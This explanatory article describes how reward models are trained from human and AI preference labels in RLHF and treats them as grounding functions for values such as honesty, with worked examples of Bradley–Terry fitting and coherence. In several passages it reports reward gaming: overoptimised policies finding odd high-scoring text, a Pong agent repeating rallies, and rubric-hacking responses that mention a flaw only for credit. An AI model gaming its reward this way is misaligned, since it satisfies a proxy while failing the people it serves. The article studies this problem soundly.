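# Reward models as grounding functions for values, and how they are trained from human and AI labels

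## How a reward model fits into the training of a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. Developers fit it to thousands of comparisons in which somebody picked the better of two responses. They then use the scores to train a language model to produce the kind of response that people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was used to train the early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Developers often ask which response is better overall, but they can also ask which is more honest or kinder. A score that predicts the answers is a candidate measure of honesty or kindness. Some researchers call a set of these measures, one for each value, a grounding function. How trustworthy such a measure is depends on how it was produced.

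### Why developers do not write the goal down as a formula

A language model takes a prompt, which is the text a user sends, and writes a response one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. This makes the model a policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, each action receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm makes actions with higher rewards more probable.

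For example, an author might ask a chat assistant whether a seriously flawed manuscript is ready for publishers. Response A praises the book warmly and omits the flaw, while Response B points it out kindly. A policy might write either response, and its developers want to make one of them more likely.

In an Atari game the reward can come straight from the score on the screen, but there is no such score for honesty. Response A may contain no false sentences, so a formula that counts them would give it full marks. A formula that penalises praise would punish an honest reader who praised a good book. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI faced the same difficulty in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To measure honesty, they would have had to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, and they had no way to find out what that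 was. They measured truthfulness instead, by counting invented facts on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text and by using a question set called TruthfulQA. They acknowledged that these measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

Some related goals have formulas, such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that optimising a learned score produced summaries that people judged better than those produced by optimising ROUGE. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already argued more generally that some of what users intend may have no precise formal definition, in which case a system has to learn the specification from feedback.

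Developers also train the model to imitate good responses written by people, but this method has limits. It penalises any departure from the human text, and as Stiennon and colleagues point out, it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. It also needs people who can write the ideal answer. For example, few people can write a good editor's letter, though many more can choose the better of two.

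### The pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues trained a model called InstructGPT, and later developers used their training process as a template. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next token of text. About 40 contractors wrote sample responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses on about 13,000 prompts, which gave them a starting policy.

The policy then samples several responses to the same prompt. Because it draws tokens at random, the author's question might produce response A on one draw and response B on another.

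An annotator then reads the responses and marks the one they prefer. This preference label records the choice but not the reason for it. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at once, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. AI models can also supply the labels, as in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022).

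The third step is to train the reward model. The researchers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then train the network until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher, using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The reward model can be much smaller than the model whose responses it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even for their policy with 175 billion, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

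In the last stage, the policy generates responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This stage uses no human labels, because the reward model extends people's judgements on a limited number of pairs to as many new responses as the training needs. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

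### The penalty that holds the policy near its starting point

A reward model has learned from one population of responses. If the policy drifts far from that population, it may come upon odd text that scores well for no good reason, the problem known as overoptimisation. So developers charge the policy for drifting. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues give, the reward for response y to prompt x is

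R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives the response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy gave it. The logarithm is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the response becomes more likely under the policy being trained than under the starting policy. Its average over responses written by the policy being trained is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

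The same scores can change the policy slightly or almost completely, depending on β. The policy that maximises this reward on average multiplies the starting odds between any two responses by e raised to the power of their score gap divided by β. Suppose the starting policy was four times as likely to write response A as response B, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds shift towards B by a factor of about 7.4, making B nearly twice as likely as A. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, making B about 5,500 times as likely as A.

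Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that for much of training the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

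### Which question the annotator answers

The pipeline runs the same way whatever the annotator had in mind, but in the manuscript example the label depends on the question. If asked which response is more honest, most annotators would choose B, since A leaves the author with a false impression. If asked which is kinder, they might split. Some would pick A for its warmth, and others would pick B because a series of rejections hurts more than a gentle warning. If asked which is better, each annotator has to weigh honesty against kindness privately and report only their choice. Reward models fitted to the three sets of answers could push the same policy in different directions.

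Bai and colleagues did something close to this on a large scale. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and mostly let the crowdworkers decide what those words meant. Workers on the first task chose the "more helpful and honest (i.e. better)" response, so a single choice combined two values and an overall judgment. Workers on the second tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, which means that they preferred the worse response in most pairs.

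The two groups of workers also had different conversations, which makes the result a little harder to interpret. Requests for help with a bank robbery put helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict far more often than requests for help with an email. Reward models trained on a mixture of both datasets handled both, and larger models did so better. Still, anyone who wants a score for honesty has reason to ask workers about honesty specifically, in conversations where the more honest response may not be better in other ways.

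The priorities annotators are told to apply also matter. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Their reward model therefore learned from a different ordering of values from the one used to judge the final model.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

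Modern reward modelling dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which looked better, usually within five seconds. From 900 such comparisons, less than an hour's work, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people gave comparisons more consistently.

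They also found that when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the reward model it was optimising had captured only part of the goal. The agent then repeated the same rally endlessly.

Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, turned the technique into a proposal for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users intend. In their proposal, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. This assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The manuscript example casts some doubt on the second assumption, since an annotator who has not noticed the flaw has little reason to prefer response B. Leike and colleagues set aside the question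 of whose preferences should count, and said that the method would work with any ethical outlook given enough feedback.

Researchers next applied reward models to language models, first in 2019, then for summarisation and later for general chat, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) recounts. For summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Part of the advantage came from the length of the summaries, and correcting for length lowered the Stiennon policies' scores by about five percentage points.

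InstructGPT applied the same method to the requests that customers were sending to OpenAI. Annotators preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves. Within weeks, Bai and colleagues followed with an assistant trained to be helpful and harmless, and they updated its reward model and policy roughly every week. Looking back over this history, Lambert and colleagues describe reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of human values.

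### Where learned reward models are still in use

Developers now have other sources of reward, but in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still describe training a reward model and then the policy as the standard framework for aligning language models with human preferences. They also describe newer one-stage methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert reports that most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry reward models.

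In mathematics and programming, checkable rewards have replaced reward models for much of the training. A program computes the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as showing that such rules can be remarkably effective, but notes that they work only where there is unambiguous ground truth. The manuscript has no unambiguous right answer, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says the same is true of the vast majority of real-world tasks.

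For open-ended tasks, some developers now use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, often with a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and the training code combines the results into a single reward. For the author's question, the judge might check whether the response mentions the flaw and whether it offers a way to fix it.

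Among published pipelines, DeepSeek's moves furthest from conventional scalar reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and has dropped scalar reward models for the rest. Instead, the policy judges responses against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. This still requires a small, varied set of human labels. DeepSeek reports better performance with this method, whereas Lambert finds that LLM judges tend to score below trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Both can be true, because a judge that scores lower on a benchmark may still produce a better policy when used in training. DeepSeek's pipeline is also weak evidence of what other companies do.

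A judge with a rubric still gives each response a numerical score, and the policy is still trained to raise that score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls rubric rewards "proxy objectives" because the policy learns to satisfy the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may differ from doing what the rubric's writers wanted. For example, a response could mention the manuscript's flaw in half a sentence and get credit for it, but leave the author as confident in the book as response A would have.

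## What a grounding function is

A grounding function gives each option in a domain a list of numbers, each measuring how well the option serves one value. The term comes from research on software agents that reason explicitly about human values, and a group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid has defined it in three papers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) examines how Swiss train passengers choose routes. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated firefighters and drivers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulated firefighters again and adds a simulated car. None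 of these studies involved a chat assistant, so treating a reward model for honesty as part of a grounding function extends the idea to a new domain.

### From a value to a list of numbers

In this framework, a value starts as a label, such as "honesty" or "comfort". The label names an abstract concept that guides people's behaviour, but it can't be used to rank anything until somebody specifies what it means in a particular domain. A domain is a set of options, such as routes for a driver or possible responses to a prompt for a chat assistant.

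The meaning of a value in a domain is a ranking of the options. For two options e and e′, e ≼ᵥ e′ means that e′ is at least as well aligned with value v as e is. The ranking has to be a weak order, which allows ties but requires every pair to be comparable and the comparisons to be transitive. Suppose the author asking about the manuscript could also get a response C, which names the flaw harshly. If B is at least as honest as A, and C is at least as honest as B, then C must be at least as honest as A. B and C might tie on honesty, with A below them, but C would probably come last on kindness.

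An alignment function aᵥ turns the ranking into numbers. It represents the ranking if, for all pairs of options,

e ≼ᵥ e′ exactly when aᵥ(e) ≤ aᵥ(e′)

A grounding function for m values is the list of their alignment functions:

G(e) = (a₁(e), a₂(e), …, aₘ(e))

Here are some invented scores for the manuscript example.

| Response | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| A: praises the book and omits the flaw | 0 | 2 |
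| B: names the flaw kindly | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: names the flaw harshly | 1 | −1 |

Each column is one alignment function, and each row is the grounding function's output for one response, so G(A) = (0, 2) and G(B) = (1, 0.5). Replacing the honesty scores with −5, 40 and 40 would leave the honesty ranking unchanged. The train study starts with a ranking and uses numbers only to represent it. In the 2026 paper on individual agents, the ranking is derived from the function, so the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. This difference is important when someone weighs several values together.

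Both versions make debatable assumptions about values, including that people can always compare two options. In the train study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that human preferences may be incomplete, partly because some values are incommensurable. Options can also be hard to compare on a single value. A reader may be unable to say whether a gentle reply is kinder than a brusque one that offers hours of practical help. This is different from a tie, because if the two replies were tied, making the first slightly warmer would make it the kinder one, but a reader who can't compare them may still be unable to after that change.

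The framework is also consequentialist, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge. It treats every value as something that an option promotes to a greater or lesser degree. Some people think an assistant must never mislead anyone, whatever the benefit. The framework can only approximate this rule, by giving misleading options a very low honesty score.

### Values, value systems and overall preferences

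The same value can have several groundings. In the 2026 paper on individual agents, for example, fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of the workload. If a team shares its work equally although one member owes the others a favour, it does well on equal distribution but badly on give and take. People can therefore disagree about whether the team is fair even if they all value fairness highly.

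A value system is one person's ranking of the options after weighing all the values. With the scores in the table, someone who weights honesty and kindness equally gets a total of 2 for A and 1.5 for B, and prefers A. Someone who counts honesty double gets 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and prefers B, even though both people accept the same grounding function.

An overall preference can also reflect things other than values, since an annotator may pick a response for its length or layout. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude this by assuming that their agents choose by their values and consider anything else only to break ties. Annotators of chat responses are not restricted in this way, so a reward model fitted to their answers about which response is "better" is closer to an average value system, with other tastes mixed in, than to a grounding function.

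Researchers often blur this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The exact percentages depend on judgement, since the reviewers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but the overall pattern would hold even with a fair amount of error.

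The word "grounding" also has an older use in the philosophy of mind. The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is the question of how symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read them. A grounding function is meant to reproduce how people apply a word such as "honesty", on the assumption that people understand the word. This leaves Harnad's question open, because a network could rank responses by honesty perfectly without understanding honesty.

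### Do people share a grounding?

The Madrid group assumes that people in a society largely agree on what the values mean in a given domain and differ mainly in how much weight they give them. The assumption is partly practical, since comparing two people's weights tells us little if both put 70% on fairness but mean different things by it. In the train study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also give the sociological reason that people absorb values from a common social environment and then decide which ones to endorse. The group's favourite example is medicine, where principles such as autonomy and beneficence have fairly settled meanings.

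Values for chat assistants are a harder case. Two annotators could disagree about which response to the author is more harmful, just as they could about which is kinder. One picks A because it would lead to rejections later, and the other picks B because its criticism hurts. The question concerns only one value, so the disagreement can't come from weighting values differently. Unless one of them misread a response, they mean different things by "harm". People can disagree about "helpfulness" in the same way, since some take it to mean telling users what they want to hear and others take it to mean advancing users' goals.

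Bai and colleagues mostly left the meanings of "helpful" and "harmful" to their crowdworkers. Smart and colleagues cite earlier criticism that researchers apply "harmlessness" vaguely and inconsistently, and they found that 91% of the papers in their sample did not name a particular group of people whose values the model should follow. These observations don't measure how often annotators disagree about meaning, but they give little reason to expect the consensus that doctors reach through shared training.

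Narrower labels can restore some agreement. The two annotators might well agree that B is more likely to hurt the author's feelings and that A is more likely to leave the author misinformed. Their dispute about harm then becomes one about how to weigh these two narrower values. So the line between a grounding and a value system depends partly on how finely one divides the values. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains language models to handle private information appropriately, uses such narrow labels. Its annotators choose between two responses and also mark whether each one leaks sensitive information and whether it omits information that the task needs.

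The drawback of narrow labels is that a developer who wants a harmless assistant still has to decide how to combine them. Some disagreements about meaning may also be too deep for narrow labels to resolve. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list the assumption of a common grounding as a limitation of their framework and say that it may fail in multicultural societies. It could fail for the same reason among the users of a popular chat assistant, who come from many cultures. In their later paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow each person a separate grounding but still assume that one social grounding is close to all of them.

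### Coherence

The group measures how well one alignment function fits many people's judgements with a quantity called coherence. Each person j in a group J labels some pairs of options, marking which one is better aligned with the value or calling it a tie. Let dⱼ be the share of person j's labels that the function contradicts. Then

coherence = 1 − (the average of dⱼ over everyone in J)

The kindness scores in the table rank A above B and B above C. Suppose three people label pairs of these responses. Ana labels all three pairs and agrees with the scores each time, so her share of disagreements is 0. Ben also labels all three but disagrees on one, judging B kinder than A, so his share is 1/3. Cleo labels only two pairs and puts B above both A and C, so her share is 1/2. The coherence is 1 − (0 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3, or about 0.72. Coherence counts people equally, however many labels each one supplies,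 so it differs from the 0.75 that pooling all eight labels would give.

Raising B's kindness score above A's would match Ben's and Cleo's labels and contradict one of Ana's, which would raise the coherence to about 0.89. No function can do better on these labels, because Ana and Ben contradict each other. The best achievable coherence is therefore a rough test of the shared-grounding assumption. If people split evenly on every pair, no function could exceed 0.5, and random scores would also average 0.5 if nobody reported ties. For a whole grounding function, the group averages the coherence over the values.

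Coherence depends only on which option in a pair scores higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 5. It also ignores pairs that nobody labelled, which seems to have mattered in the train study. The data covered 388 people who had each chosen between two routes nine times, but nobody had asked them which route was more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built the value labels from the routes' features, counting a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. The learned functions reached a coherence of 1.0, but people's labels could hardly have conflicted, because one rule had produced them all.

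In 28% of cases the two features conflicted, and the researchers left the comfort label open. When they fitted a single value system to the whole group, it put 99% of its weight on comfort and almost none on time or cost. They suggest that the open cases may have made this possible. If so, the "comfort" score had partly become a score for whatever made people choose a route, even though its coherence with the comfort labels stayed perfect.

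### When two grounding functions are equivalent

Two grounding functions can rank the options identically on every value and still lead to different choices. In the table, doubling every honesty score leaves the honesty ranking unchanged. But somebody who weighs the two values equally now gets 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and switches from A to B. Doubling the honesty scores has the same effect as doubling the weight given to honesty.

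For this reason Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a stricter test. Write w·G(e) for the weighted total of an option's scores. Two grounding functions G and Ĝ are equivalent over a set of options if, for every permitted set of weights w and every pair of options e and e′,

w·G(e) ≥ w·G(e′) exactly when w·Ĝ(e) ≥ w·Ĝ(e′)

They prove that two functions pass this test if G(e) = b·Ĝ(e) + K, where b is a positive number and K is a list of constants, one for each value. Adding 10 to every honesty score is therefore allowed, because it raises all responses equally. Multiplying the scores for all values by the same positive number is also allowed, but rescaling the scores for only one value generally is not.

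Ordinary preference labels record only which option won, and a learner can match them all while getting the relative sizes of the gaps wrong. The 2026 paper on individual agents therefore uses graded labels. For options e and e′, the label is

y = exp aᵥ(e) / [exp aᵥ(e) + exp aᵥ(e′)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, but here it expresses how much better one option is, rather than how often people choose it. If B scores 1 on honesty and A scores 0, the label for B over A is about 0.73, and the gap of 1 can be calculated from the exact label. If a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the gaps determine every score up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect the gaps. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true function and that training finds the best fit, and it covers only the options that appear in the comparisons.

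Real people don't give labels like 0.73. The researchers suggest asking them to rate each option on a scale and computing the label from the two ratings, though this brings back the inconsistency that led Christiano and colleagues to prefer comparisons.

### The firefighter experiments

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fire in a high-rise building. At each step a firefighter takes an action, such as evacuating the occupants, containing the fire or preparing equipment. The simulation's two values are "professionalism", which means following good firefighting practice, and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk. Evacuating people from a fierce fire in a poorly understood building scores well on proximity but can score badly on professionalism. For each value, a table of true rewards assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every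 action in each of 1,200 situations.

The researchers generated 10,000 pairs of action sequences, each 50 steps long, and used the true rewards to compute a graded label for every pair and value. They then trained a small neural network for each value on the features of the situations and the labels, without giving it the true rewards. To check for equivalence, they drew 1,000 random pairs of sequences and compared the rankings from the learned and true functions under six sets of weights. The rankings matched in 98.7% to 99.5% of cases. In a simulated road network they matched every time, but there the neural network received fuel use, discomfort and travel time as inputs, so it had little left to learn.

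These results show that the method can recover a grounding function from ideal labels. The labels had no errors, showed the sizes of the gaps, and all came from a single true function.

The later firefighter study is closer to ordinary reward modelling. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated 15 people with five different value systems and gave the learner about 1,500 labels per value, each recording only a preference or a tie. On held-out comparisons, the learned functions had a coherence of about 0.86 for both values. But policies trained to maximise the learned rewards scored 0 on a measure of how well a set of policies serves the two true values together, compared with 40.5 for policies trained on the true rewards.

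A second method kept collecting new labels while the policy trained, on the kinds of behaviour the policy was producing at the time. Its coherence rose to 0.97 for professionalism and 0.95 for proximity, and its policies scored about 39. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from labelling more relevant behaviour and how much from having more labels. The drop from 99% to 86% between the two studies also may not be due to the plain labels alone, because the later study had far fewer labels. The comparison does show that a function can agree with most held-out judgements about a value and still have disastrous results when a policy is trained to maximise it.

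### Value scores for text

The closest parallel for language models is in *VALUEFLOW*, by Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026). They collected 10,000 texts for each of a range of values, including benevolence and fairness, and prompted language models to rank the texts by how strongly they expressed the value, usually two at a time. For each value separately, they fitted a score for every text with the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length. They score a new response by ranking it against texts they have already scored. This gives one number per text and value, which has the form of a grounding function.

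They also compared this approach with asking the models for direct ratings on a scale from −10 to 10. With direct ratings, models disagreed 48% of the time on whether a text supported or opposed the value, compared with 29% with rankings. Rankings also matched an existing set of human-labelled comparisons more often, at 84% compared with 77% for direct ratings. Rankings are clearly more consistent, although 29% is still a lot of disagreement about something so basic.

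These scores differ from a measure of how well a response serves a value in two ways. First, a text can express a value strongly without serving it, as response A would if it opened with a paragraph on how much honesty matters between writers and readers. Second, Kim and colleagues fit and rescale each value separately, so a 5 for benevolence and a 5 for fairness may not represent equal amounts of anything, and adding them could run into the problem of stretched scales.

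*PrivacyAlign* is closer to how a chat assistant is trained, since it turns human judgements about privacy into a reward. One version trains a reward model on the annotations, and the other gives an LLM judge the annotations for the same prompt. Both compare two responses at a time. Such a system could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no alignment function could represent its preferences.

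### The argument that a reward model grounds a value

Suppose a developer asks annotators which of two responses is more honest, trains a reward model on their answers, and claims that the model's score measures honesty well enough to train on. The argument for this claim has four premises.

1. One number per response can summarise how responses compare on honesty.
2. The preference labels report honesty.
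3. The trained network reproduces the ordering on responses it has not seen.
4. The ordering still holds after developers train a policy to score highly.

If all four premises are true, the score is an alignment function for honesty, and a set of such scores for several values is a grounding function. Someone who only wants to rank an existing assistant's responses doesn't need the fourth premise if those responses resemble the ones in the training data. In the firefighter studies, the first two premises were true by construction because the researchers computed the labels from numerical rewards for the value in question. When human annotators provide the labels, all four premises are uncertain.

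The first premise fails if the judgements contain cycles or if people can't compare some of the responses. It also needs a method for turning yes-or-no choices into numbers. "Fitting scores to pairwise labels" explains the usual method and its assumptions.

Annotators can undermine the second premise by overlooking the manuscript's flaw or by rewarding a pleasant tone when the question was about honesty. The premise also doesn't specify whose grounding the labels reflect, and annotators may read the same criterion differently. The sections "What a human label records" and "What an AI label records, and how it compares with a human one" examine the premise for each kind of annotator.

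As for the third premise, the simulated firefighter's network received a short list of relevant features, whereas a reward model has to detect honesty in free text, where honesty may correlate with length or a confident style. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten leading open reward models by scoring every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a value-laden prompt, and found marked differences between models with similar training. When two models rank the same replies differently, at least one ranking is wrong. "What reward models learn besides the value" and "Testing whether a reward model tracks a value" discuss this premise further.

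The fourth premise failed in the later firefighter study, where policies trained on a mostly accurate function were useless. The section "What happens when a model is trained to raise the score" covers the evidence from language models.

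## Fitting scores to pairwise labels

Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn preference labels into scores. It comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 work on ranking by paired comparisons. The formula determines what the scores mean and bears on the argument's first premise, that one number per response can summarise how responses compare on honesty.

### From a language model to a score

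A language model's layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token. According to Liu and colleagues, the list has 4,096 numbers in a small Llama model and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. A reward model replaces the usual final layer with one that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. Lambert explains that this layer usually uses the hidden state at the last token, which can draw on the whole prompt and response.

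The same network scores response A and response B separately. If the scores are r_A and r_B, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers B:

P(B preferred to A) = e^(r_B) / [e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)] = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any score gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator chose B, it minimises

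loss = −log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is small if the network gave the actual choice a high probability, and it grows steadily as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

| Score gap in favour of the chosen response | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose that early in training the network scores A at 0.4 and B at −0.1 for honesty, which gives B a 38% chance of being the annotator's choice. The annotator chooses B. The loss then falls as r_B rises and as r_A falls, in both cases at a rate of 0.62, the probability that the network gave to A. If training moved the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, B would gain 0.062 and A would lose the same amount, so the gap r_B − r_A would go from −0.5 to about −0.38. If the network had already given B a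 95% chance, the same step size would have moved each score by only 0.005.

In practice, training changes the scores by changing the network's weights. Liu and colleagues point out that if the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer learns, the fit is a logistic regression on the difference between the two hidden states. Each weight multiplies one number in the hidden state and changes in proportion to how much that number differs between B and A. Weights increase on numbers that are higher for B because it names the flaw, but also on numbers that are higher because B is more formal. A label on one pair therefore also changes the scores of responses that nobody has labelled, which can improve or worsen those scores.

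### The best-fitting gap

Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, and 77 of them call B more honest. With g for the gap r_B − r_A, the total loss is

−77 log σ(g) − 23 log σ(−g)

Each of the 77 labels pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − σ(g), and each of the other 23 pulls it down with a force of σ(g). The forces balance when σ(g) is 0.77, so the best-fitting gap is ln(77/23), or about 1.21. If 65 of the annotators call A kinder, a separate reward model for kindness has a best-fitting gap of ln(65/35), or about 0.62, in favour of A. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that also covers RLHF, shows more generally that minimising this loss brings the predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones in KL divergence.

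Even with 100 labels, the gap is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.7 for honesty and about 0.2 to 1.0 for kindness. Real datasets often have only one label per pair.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public leaderboard that used the same formula to rank 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, far too little to estimate its score separately. The fit can still work because the network gives similar scores to responses with similar hidden states. Labels on thousands of other pairs in which one reply hides bad news can substitute for the 99 missing annotators. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted gaps approach the true ones as labels accumulate, if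 true quality varies smoothly with the hidden state and few pairs have a nearly certain winner.

### Unanimous labels, ties and margins

If all 100 annotators choose B, the loss has no minimum. A gap of 5 gives their choice a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%, and any wider gap lowers the loss slightly more. This is common, because a pair with only one label is always unanimous. A large network could memorise its training pairs and keep widening every gap, and the size of the gaps would then depend on when the developers stopped training.

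Lambert says that developers therefore usually make only one pass through the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compares several ways of training reward models, found that further passes drastically increased the loss on held-out data. Lambert also describes a related problem with InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked several responses to each prompt. When the researchers shuffled the resulting pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they instead put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

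Regularisation stops gaps from growing without limit by adding a penalty for large ones. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared gap, the gap for a unanimous pair settles at about 2.8, and the honesty gap shrinks from 1.21 to 1.09. The largest gaps then depend on the developer's choice of penalty as much as on the labels.

Developers can also pool several annotators' choices into one soft label between 0 and 1. A single label of 0.77 has the same best-fitting gap as the 100 separate choices. But if all three people on a panel agree, the label is still 1 and the best-fitting gap is unlimited. Capping labels at 0.95 would limit the gap to about 2.9.

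The way ties are counted can change the score gap considerably. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) counts a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose 40 annotators call B more honest, 10 choose A and 50 see no difference. Counting the ties as half-wins gives 65 to 35 and a gap of 0.62. Discarding them gives 40 to 10 and a gap of 1.39. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could not mark two valid responses as equal, and their guidelines told them to choose the shorter one if everything else was tied. A reward model fitted to such labels can learn to favor shorter responses for their own sake.

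Some annotators also record how much better the chosen response is. For Llama 2, Meta used this information by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(gap − m)

If m is 3 for "much better", a network that scores the chosen response only 1 higher ranks the pair correctly but incurs a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.31 under the ordinary formula. With a margin of 3 on every label, the best-fitting gap for a split of 77 to 23 rises from 1.21 to about 3.85. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less after scaling. *HelpSteer2-Preference* instead multiplies the ordinary loss by m, so a "much better" label counts three times. This "scaled" loss gives clear preferences more influence without requiring a gap of any particular size.

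*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a margin to represent agreement. The researchers had Llama 3 label each training pair ten times, and set the margin at 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous one. To test the reward model, they had three people estimate how ten people would divide over each of 150 pairs. Adding the margin raised the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers. On the other 44, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is small and so is the test, but the ordinary model did worse on questions like the author's, about which people can reasonably disagree.

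### What the score does not contain

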